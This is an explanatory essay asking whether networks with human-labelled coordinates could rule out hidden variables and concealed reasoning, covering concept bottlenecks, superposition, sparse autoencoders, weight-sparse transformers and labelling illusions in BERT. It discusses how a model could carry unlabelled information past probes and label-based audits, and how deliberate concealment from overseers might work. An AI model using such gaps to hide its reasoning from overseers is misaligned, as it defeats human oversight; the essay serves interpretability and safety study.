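# Can interpretable coordinates rule out concealed reasoning in a neural network?

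## The claim and the six premises it rests on

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through successive stages of arithmetic. Developers choose the arithmetic and the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of adjustable values, and nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers passed between stages. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers stand for and how they produce the output. Most interpretability researchers study networks that are already trained, but some designers would rather build networks that people can read from the start. They require every number at some internal stage to stand for a named property, such as temperature, speed or the presence of a bone spur.

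That requirement readily suggests that if a person can read every number, the network has no room for hidden variables or concealed reasoning. This claim about safety would be valuable if it were true. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms struggle to rule out behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, and that the same opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the risk is real. A network that could not conceal its reasoning would settle the matter by design. Readable numbers can be useful without providing that guarantee, so the guarantee needs its own argument.

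### Representations, coordinates and axes

A representation is the list of numbers that a network holds at some stage of its computation. Suppose a small network receives a photograph and, halfway through its computation, holds the numbers (3, 1, 0.5). They stand for the brightness of the left half of the photograph, the brightness of the right half and the amount of red. Each number is a coordinate, and its label is the human-readable meaning someone gives it. The three numbers define a point in a three-dimensional space.

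An engineer could describe the same point with different axes. If the new coordinates are the sum of the two brightnesses, their difference, and the amount of red, the point is written as (4, 2, 0.5). No information is lost, since half of 4 + 2 gives back 3 and half of 4 − 2 gives back 1. The first coordinate now stands for the total brightness of the picture, and the second for how much brighter the left side is than the right. No single coordinate had either meaning under the old axes, but the network could still use both, because a stage of a neural network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous stage's coordinates, and the sum and the difference are both weighted sums. A coordinate's label therefore depends on the choice of axes, and a network can use directions that lie between the labelled ones.

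A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, and researchers often look for features as directions of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy case with three neurons. A researcher gets the system to process cats in various contexts, averages the resulting numbers to get something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treats the line from zero to that point as a candidate "cat direction". This is a simple form of linear probe, a tool for testing whether a property can be read from a network's internal numbers. In a real network, the space has thousands of dimensions, and a direction may involve many of them.

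### Hidden variables and concealed reasoning

In statistics, a hidden or latent variable is one that nobody has measured. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* defines a factor as an unobserved variable that explains how two or more observed variables move together. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and a statistician may explain this by positing a general mathematical ability that the data don't record.

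Unlike with a school, the developers of a neural network can print every number it holds, so they can observe every coordinate, though they may not know what each one means. In the debate over readable networks, a hidden variable is a quantity that influences the system's behaviour but that no label describes. Suppose the photograph network guessed the time of day from the difference between the left and right brightnesses, while its labels listed only the two brightnesses and the amount of red. The direction of the light would then be a hidden variable, though a harmless one that anyone could compute from the printout.

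A representation can also carry information that the system doesn't use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed. A traveller navigating by the map exploits only the information about the streets. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for a system's internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The information about ink does not meet these conditions because the traveller's behaviour does not depend on it.

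Experiments have found information in trained networks that a probe can read but the network does not appear to use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a test in which researchers added a property to the data as random noise, unrelated to the task. The network still encoded the property, and a probe recovered it at rates considerably above chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. It compared what a probe could read with what happened when researchers replaced some of the network's internal numbers with others, a technique known as patching. In the final layer, a probe could read accurate counts from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.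 The middle-layer result matters for certifying that a network hides nothing, because it shows that a network can use information that a probe fails to find.

A more direct test is to remove the information a probe has found and see whether behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that earlier researchers ran this test, called amnesic probing, and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

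Concealed reasoning requires both hidden information and a later computation that uses it to determine behaviour, so an auditor who finds unlabelled information has not yet found concealed reasoning. The argument for readable coordinates is that they would leave no unlabelled information for a later computation to use. Much of its appeal is that checking a list of labels looks far easier than checking everything a network does with the information.

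*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out the standard philosophical view that deception means intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. A network can conceal something in the broader sense without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the training images for an x-ray model come from two hospitals, one of which sees sicker patients. The model may learn to tell the two scanners apart simply because doing so reduces its errors, and no label will mention scanners if nobody thought of them. To conceal something deliberately, the system would also have to represent what its overseers can see and choose its internal states accordingly.

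Whether concealment is deliberate or accidental affects how useful a test is. A system that hides things on purpose might change its code when the test changes, but there is no reason to expect an accidental code to do so. The distinction matters less for the guarantee, because a claim that no room remains for concealed reasoning has to hold in both cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also points out that a person can deceive by omission, without saying anything false, so deception is possible even if every label is true.

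### Where the claim arises

The theory of conceptual spaces, first proposed by Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, is the philosophical ancestor of the idea of locating meanings in a space with named axes. The axes are qualities by which people compare things, such as weight, temperature, taste and pitch. An object is a point, and a concept is a region. Gärdenfors adds that natural categories form convex regions, which means that anything lying between two members of a category is also a member. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade on the straight line between them. Gärdenfors proposed the theory to explain how people learn and organise concepts, not to establish what a mind could conceal.

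KAIA (Knowledge Architecture for Intelligent Agents) applies a similar picture to software. Tiffney Renee, an independent researcher working alone, began the project in April 2026 and published an overview, *KAIA Research Series An Introduction to Geometric Context Modeling* (2026), in May. KAIA gives every word a position in a 13-dimensional space whose axes are measurable oppositions such as temperature, speed and dominance. A conversation traces a path through the space, and KAIA keeps its context in a vector that stays at 52 bytes however long the conversation runs. On the funding site Manifund, Renee reports that convexity between opposite poles held across 15 consecutive experiments. Renee also says that the project independently reached ideas found in several bodies of work, including Gärdenfors's, and discovered those works afterwards.

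The main preprint, which lists its author as Tiffney Bare, reports scores on benchmarks for this kind of system, including 85% for routing requests to the right software agent, 70% for classifying a user's intent and 40% for completing analogies at the first attempt. These scores measure how well KAIA does its tasks, not whether the 13 numbers carry anything besides the oppositions that name them. Renee does not claim that they carry nothing else. In a forum post introducing the project, Tiffney links the research to work on deceptive behaviour in AI models, but does not say that a system built this way could hide nothing.

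Another forum proposal from 2026 does come close to this claim. It addresses mesa-objectives, which are goals that a network acquires during training and that differ from the one its designers set. The proposed system would process signals about itself and about the outside world in one shared stream. Training would penalise, among other things, statistical dependence between the network's representations of the two, so that a hidden objective would have "no substrate to form in". The argument relies on removing a boundary between self and world and does not involve readable labels. Like the argument about coordinates, though, it removes the place where a secret could be held and concludes that there are no secrets. Its author had no experimental results and asked readers whether one of the penalties really blocks hiding or only moves it elsewhere.

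The best-studied design of this family is the concept bottleneck, in which researchers train a network's coordinates to match concepts they have chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)). The function g takes an input x, such as a knee x-ray, and produces one number for each of k concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The function f predicts the severity of arthritis from those k numbers. The prediction depends on the x-ray "entirely through the bottleneck", and training pushes each coordinate towards its own concept. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that number and see how the prediction changes.

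Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept values supplied by human annotators and receives g's output only when the model is in use. In the sequential scheme, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In the joint scheme, both learn together, and a weight λ sets the importance of accuracy on the concepts relative to accuracy on the final task. A very small λ turns the joint model into an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

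The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the joint model had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds and the standard network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues offered the design as a way for people to interpret and correct a model, not as proof that a model conceals nothing. They warned that an intervention means little when the predicted concepts differ from the true ones.

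The definition has barely changed since. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a network that predicts a set of predefined concepts and then predicts the target from those concepts alone, but it also describes leakage, in which the concept coordinates carry extra information that the final prediction relies on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class concept bottlenecks as designs with a semantic constraint, meaning that people fix the concepts in advance. Other designs impose structural constraints such as sparsity, where only a few internal connections or coordinates are active, and let the network find its own features. Barez and colleagues suggest that designs that allow this discovery may suit safety work better, because the failures that worry people most are often ones nobody thought to name.

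People who want to build interpretability into training state the ambition more generally. In *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, hisku writes that a model trained to be interpretable should be "legible by construction" if the approach works. Guide Labs, the company that makes the language model Steerling-8B, has a similar aim. Its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), describes in *Interpretable Intelligence* models that engineers design from the start so that people can audit, steer and understand them. Legibility is a weaker property than the absence of concealed reasoning. The strong claim is best treated as an argument that these designs invite, and it is worth stating carefully whether or not any particular designer would endorse it.

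### Measuring information

A careful statement needs a way to say how much a number reveals, and information theory supplies one. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it. The usual unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no answer settles how it landed. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes out at about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads will usually be right. The formula is

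H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each outcome. An outcome contributes more surprise the less likely it is, and entropy is the average surprise.

Mutual information measures how far learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman's example is smoke and fire: someone who knows whether there is smoke is less uncertain about whether there is fire. The coin allows exact figures. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the friend ignores the coin and calls at random, the call removes none. If the friend is right nine times in ten, the listener still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty after hearing the call, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

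I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

A coordinate's label can be correct and still leave out information that the coordinate carries. Suppose the friend always writes the first coin's result correctly on a slip of paper, but uses blue ink when a second coin has landed heads and black ink when it has landed tails. Someone who takes the slip to mean "result of the first coin" reads it correctly and receives one bit, but the slip also carries another bit, about the second coin. Conditional mutual information measures this surplus, which is the information the slip gives about the second coin to a reader who already knows the result of the first. A coordinate is exclusive if it has no such surplus about anything.

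These quantities don't show whether a network uses the information they measure. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and Barez and colleagues caution that such measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms. They are better suited to measuring how much room there is for concealed information. KAIA's vector of 52 bytes can hold at most 416 bits, or 32 bits for each of the 13 axes. A reader who distinguished ten levels on every axis would take in at most about 43 bits. Even a short vector can therefore hold much more than a reader takes in, although the rest may be only fine rounding, and there is no evidence that KAIA uses it.

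### The argument and its premises

The most plausible form of the argument is that if a designer gets the labels right and routes everything through them, then a person who reads the labels knows everything in the network's state that bears on its behaviour. The argument needs six premises, each of which closes a gap that would remain even if all the earlier ones were true.

1. **Each coordinate can have a single meaning.** Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case: a neuron that is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers manipulate it. The argument needs every coordinate to be like this, and it needs the meaning to be one that people can grasp. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words.

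2. **The human label states that meaning correctly on all inputs.** A coordinate may have one meaning and still bear the wrong name, or a name that fits the examples somebody checked and fails elsewhere. Koh and colleagues estimate the match between coordinate and concept on data that they held back from training, and note that a skewed sample can make a model look accurate when it has learned the wrong cue. The guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

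3. **The value carries nothing beyond the label.** This is exclusivity. The word on the slip of paper was true, and the ink still gave away the second coin. In the terms of information theory, once a reader knows what the label states about an input, the exact value of the coordinate should provide zero further bits about that input.

4. **The coordinates together carry nothing beyond their separate labels.** A reader who checks labels one at a time can miss what a combination reveals. Left brightness and right brightness, both correctly labelled, together give the direction of the light. That combination is easy to guess, but the premise has to exclude every combination the network could use, including those that no reader would think to compute.

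5. **The situation fixes the values.** Suppose that two different internal states would both be truthful descriptions of the same scene. A network that can settle on either has a choice, and a choice between two equally likely options can carry one bit to any later stage that knows the code. The argument therefore needs the entropy of the representation to be zero once the situation is given.

6. **Everything that determines behaviour passes through these coordinates and is visible there.** Koh and colleagues contrast their design with models that predict the concepts and then give the final stage both the concepts and the raw input. Such a model has a side channel, and overwriting a concept no longer isolates its effect. The words "visible there" also rule out a long calculation after the labelled stage that starts from honest values and reaches its decision by steps that no label describes.

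If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows. Any hidden variable would have to lie either in the coordinates or outside them. The last premise rules out anything outside, and the other five ensure that everything in the coordinates is read. There would then be no hidden variables or unlabelled combinations for concealed reasoning to use.

The argument fails if any premise is false, but that would not show that a given network conceals anything. Some other fact about the network, such as its training or its limited capacity, would then have to rule out concealment. Most of the premises can also fail by degrees. For example, a coordinate might carry a hundredth of a bit of information beyond its label, or a thousand bits. A designer who wanted only to limit hidden information could accept a hundredth of a bit, but the claim that no room is left for concealment requires the surplus to be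 exactly zero.

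## Superposition and the search for one meaning per coordinate

Trained networks often violate the first premise, that each coordinate can have a single meaning. A neuron here is a coordinate at a stage where the network applies a simple function to each number separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars and paws. In a small language model, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one feature monosemantic.

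To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and look for a common theme among those that activate the neuron most strongly. When a neuron responds to both a cat's paw and the front of a car, Elhage and colleagues can't rule out that the two share some deep property that people have missed, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things. Other neurons in image networks respond to one kind of thing, such as curves, and researchers have confirmed a handful of these curve detectors with seven separate lines of evidence. A coordinate can therefore have a single meaning, but it is difficult to achieve this for every coordinate in a network.

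### How five features fit into two coordinates

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to understand completely. The network takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and then tries to recover the original:

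h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights, and each column is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature back, the network computes how far h points along that feature's direction, adds an offset b and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, and errors on important features count for more.

The researchers generated the features artificially, so they knew exactly what the network had to store. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A feature that is usually zero is called sparse. Most real properties are sparse. For example, few photographs contain a dog's snout, and few sentences mention any particular person.

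The network stored more features when they were sparser. In one experiment, it had two coordinates for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five.

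The reason is easiest to see with two features and one coordinate. Suppose a network has to store how much dog and how much car a picture contains, both matter equally, and each is present with probability p. If the network stores only the dog value, its best guess for the car is the average, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, the coordinate can hold the dog value minus the car value, so that positive numbers mean dog and negative numbers mean car. This works perfectly unless the picture contains both, when the values partly cancel. The expected squared error over all pictures is p²/3.

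If p is 0.1, dropping the car gives an error of 0.031, while sharing the coordinate gives only 0.003. If both features are always present, dropping the car gives 0.083 and sharing gives 0.333. As p falls below 4/7, the better choice switches abruptly from storing one feature cleanly to storing two with interference. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of jump, which they call a phase change, both in their formulas and in trained networks.

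When the network was trained on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how much they overlap. If the directions are drawn as arrows of length one, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the pentagon, neighbours have a dot product of 0.309 and all other pairs have −0.809.

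| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Reading when only A is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 |
| C | −0.809 | 0.588 | −0.809 |
| D | −0.809 | −0.588 | −0.809 |
| E | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0.309 |

The first coordinate responds to all five features and the second to four of them, so neither has a single meaning. The network can still recover the features. When only A is active, ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D, which leaves false readings of 0.309 for B and E. Lengthening every arrow by about a fifth raises A's reading from 1 to 1.447 and the false readings from 0.309 to 0.447. The readings grow by more than a fifth because the network uses each arrow twice, once to store the feature and once to read it. An offset of −0.447 then leaves exactly 1 for A and 0 for everything else. One drawback is that weaker values of A come out too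 low.

The scheme fails when several features are active at once. If A and C are both at full strength, the two coordinates hold (0.191, 0.588), exactly what B alone would produce at a strength of 0.618. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the two coordinates, and the network would output B even though B is absent. With each feature active 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 2% of inputs, so the network loses little. If each were active half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs.

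Networks can also compute with overlapping features without separating them first, which matters more for concealed reasoning than storage does. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons among more than 20 features and still produced useful approximations.

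Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but later work has found similar behaviour in larger ones. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the representation of a picture containing both. The effect held statistically over further examples and did not appear in the raw pixels. This supports the idea that features add together as directions, though it doesn't show that there are more features than coordinates. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Sparse Transformer*. They built a small language model with largely interpretable neurons and trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the original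 neurons.

### Why there is room for so many directions

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions. But if a network still works when directions overlap slightly, the number it can use grows exponentially with n.

A random construction shows why. Each direction is a list of n coin flips, written as +1 or −1 and scaled to length one. The dot product of two such directions is an average of n numbers that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). A set of N directions contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose dot product exceeds ε in size is below N²e^(−nε²/2). If N is at most e^(nε²/4), that expected number is below one, so at least one set of N directions has no such pair.

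With an allowed overlap of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the number of coordinates squares the guaranteed number of directions. Every active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others, so a network can't use all these directions at once, but it can use them if only a few are active on any one input. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when a sparse list can be recovered from a shorter one.

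This guarantee is useless for a representation as short as KAIA's 13 numbers, but each coordinate can still hold two features if they point in opposite directions. An axis that runs from cold to hot already works this way. That does no harm when describing one thing that can't be both hot and cold, but in a sentence about hot soup in a cold kitchen, the two values could cancel out and leave the coordinate at lukewarm.

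### Why a coordinate's meaning depends on the axes

Coordinates can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, the sum and difference of the photograph's two brightnesses each depend on both brightnesses, even though two coordinates are enough to give each brightness its own.

In the toy model, the choice of axes does not affect the output. Rotating every stored direction replaces W with OW, where O is a rotation. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) equals WᵀW because the two rotations cancel. Turning the pentagon by 45 degrees moves feature A from (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) and changes what both coordinates mean, but every output stays the same. Engineers can also change the axes in a large network wherever a representation has only weighted sums on either side. They multiply the representation by any invertible matrix and fold the inverse into the next stage's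 weights.

An architecture has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes it treats differently from others, when some operation acts on the coordinates one by one. ReLU is the usual example. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If an engineer first rotates (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along.

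In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, have favoured axes, but the residual stream, the running list of numbers that successive layers read from and add to, does not. Training can also favour certain axes. A penalty on the absolute size of each coordinate is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.707, 0.707), although the two vectors have the same length, so it favours vectors that lie along an axis. Training a concept bottleneck favours the labelled axes.

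Favoured axes make it more likely that a neuron has a single meaning, but they don't guarantee it. When Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model, many neurons came to represent one feature each, but neurons represented more features as the features became sparser. In the absolute-value network, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. The primary feature would account for nearly all of the neuron's strongest activations, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would wrongly call the neuron monosemantic.

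### Softmax linear units

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to push features onto the axes of a real language model. They replaced the function that MLP layers apply to each number with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. Multiplying each coordinate by its share suppresses the small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one axis, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while a feature spread over four axes, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

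To test the design, evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each ordinary counterpart, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion adjustable values, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

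On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Following SoLU with a step called LayerNorm removed this penalty, and models then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size. But LayerNorm rescales a list of numbers so that its overall size no longer matters. A spread-out feature that SoLU had shrunk could therefore return at full strength.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is where the overlapping features went. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the sorter knew which examples were which. Still, the result fits the changes in performance, which fell when the model could no longer use overlapping features and recovered when it could use them again. They warned that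 anyone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and believe they understood everything. They later lost confidence in the test itself, because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to its other activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach leaves the network alone and looks for better axes afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a representation h as a much longer list z with few nonzero entries, and then reconstructs h from it:

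z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers hope that each entry of z will correspond to one feature that the original network stored in superposition.

Researchers had earlier applied the idea to lists of numbers that represent words. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people tried to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the original coordinates and 71% when they came from a sparse version. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features.

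The reconstruction is never perfect, and it is hard to know what it misses because nobody has a list of a real network's true features. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using their own language model, in which exactly eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time, so each layer's output is a sum of eight known directions. They gave an autoencoder the correct number of neurons in one layer (8,192) and the number active at once, then trained it on that layer.

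A method can reproduce a representation closely while dividing it into the wrong pieces. The autoencoder had a normalised squared error of 0.038, where zero would be a perfect copy. But on average, the learned direction closest to a true neuron's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, or an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder, a related tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, did better, with an error of 0.01 and an average similarity of 0.709, or about 45 degrees.

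Even a small average error matters for a guarantee, because rare features contribute little to the average and could lie mostly in the part of h that the autoencoder leaves out. If the network keeps using h, that part can still affect later stages. If an engineer replaces h with ĥ, the missing part can no longer affect the output, but the result is a different network and may behave differently.

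The original neurons may also be better units than this line of work assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. This makes neurons useful for tracing how a model performs a particular task, but it doesn't show that each neuron has the same single meaning across tasks.

### Building sparsity into the network

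The model that Korznikov and colleagues used as a test case is itself an attempt at monosemantic coordinates. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. To score its neurons, a separate language model described each neuron's strongest activations, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 66.7% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting how many neurons were active rather than from having more of them.

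The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with equal performance. Across 35 models, the researchers estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons overall, which suggests that greater sparsity need not make models impractically large. But the neurons add their outputs to a residual stream with only 256 coordinates. The directions of 8,192 neurons can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions, so features still overlap there even if every neuron has a single meaning.

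In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

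The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level, and the part that remained is called a circuit. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and a later component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

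Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the quotation circuit against the full range of training data and found that only some had exactly one meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread across several parts that also did other jobs. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful to a network, or that much wider models might get rid of it.

The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still list the extra computation and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

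In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits in most cases but found that removing parts of a network can create a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The removal procedure still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. In another case, a coordinate that responded to female names in the reduced network responded to male names in the full one. These results count against the removal procedure, and Drori draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But they mean that a tidy circuit is weak evidence about what its coordinates mean in the full network.

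Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, kept the whole network and studied when each weight matters. They set a weight to zero, found the text on which the predictions changed most, had a language model write a short rule describing that text, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

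Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but 85% of the remaining weights in the better model still had no reliable rule in this test. Some of them may have simple roles that the test could not express, since its rules mostly described one or two neighbouring words or symbols. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### What a single meaning per coordinate requires

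Premise 1 requires enough coordinates for every feature the network uses. That number is hard to know in advance because some features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million words or word fragments. A designer who provides a coordinate for each of a hundred chosen concepts still doesn't know how many features would help with the task.

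Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition would lose much of its advantage if a network had to compute only its active coordinates, because splitting a shared neuron into several dedicated ones would then add little computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by using only some blocks of neurons for each input, but Korznikov and colleagues note that the active parts of these models remain polysemantic.

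Premise 1 also needs training pressure that keeps features apart and aligns them with the labelled axes. In the toy model, penalizing the absolute size of the coordinates removed superposition, but the network's error rose because it dropped less important features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the strength of weight decay, a routine training setting that limits the size of a network's weights, also changed how much superposition appeared in toy models.

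Training a model to spread out its representations is not enough to give each coordinate one meaning, because a set of directions stays equally spread out however it is rotated. *GeoLAN* (Pan and Woodard, 2026) penalised language models for crowding their representations into a narrow range of directions. The penalty reduced crowding in a model with 8 billion parameters but increased it in one with 1 billion. Pan and Woodard suggest that small models need to pack concepts together. This would fit the toy model, although the amount of crowding does not show how many features a model represents.

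The toy model gives some reason to hope that each coordinate can have one meaning. Because superposition appears and disappears abruptly, Elhage and colleagues think that every model may have a regime without any. A network stays in that regime only if the training penalty for squeezing in another feature outweighs the benefit, which depends on the task as much as on the network's design.

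## When the human label for a coordinate is wrong

Even if every coordinate has a single meaning, somebody still has to work out what it is. The second premise requires the resulting label to be correct on every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

A label is a hypothesis, and researchers usually base it on the inputs that activate a coordinate most strongly, which are a small and unusual sample. Even a random sample can miss a label's failures. If a label fails on a fraction r of inputs, it has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing n random checks, so a label that fails on a quarter of inputs has about a 6% chance of passing ten. To be 95% confident that a label fails on fewer than one input in a million, a researcher would need about three million random checks without a failure, on the same mix of inputs that the network will receive in use.

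### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a coordinate's label can depend on the sample of sentences used to choose it. They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They recorded the 768 numbers that summarise each sentence in the final layer. They then picked coordinates at random and looked at the sentences from each source that activated each coordinate most strongly.

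The sentences that most activated coordinate 221 differed between datasets, although the network was the same. On the Quora questions, they were questions about what a song meant. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described past events. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Somebody who had looked only at Quora could have had good evidence for labelling the coordinate "questions about songs".

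To find out how common this was, annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction in the space, or random sentences, and the annotators did not know whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four sources, coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

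The result for random directions matters most for the second premise. A readable pattern is evidence that a coordinate encodes a concept only if such patterns are rarer along random directions. Here they were just as common, so finding one is very little evidence that the coordinate encodes a concept.

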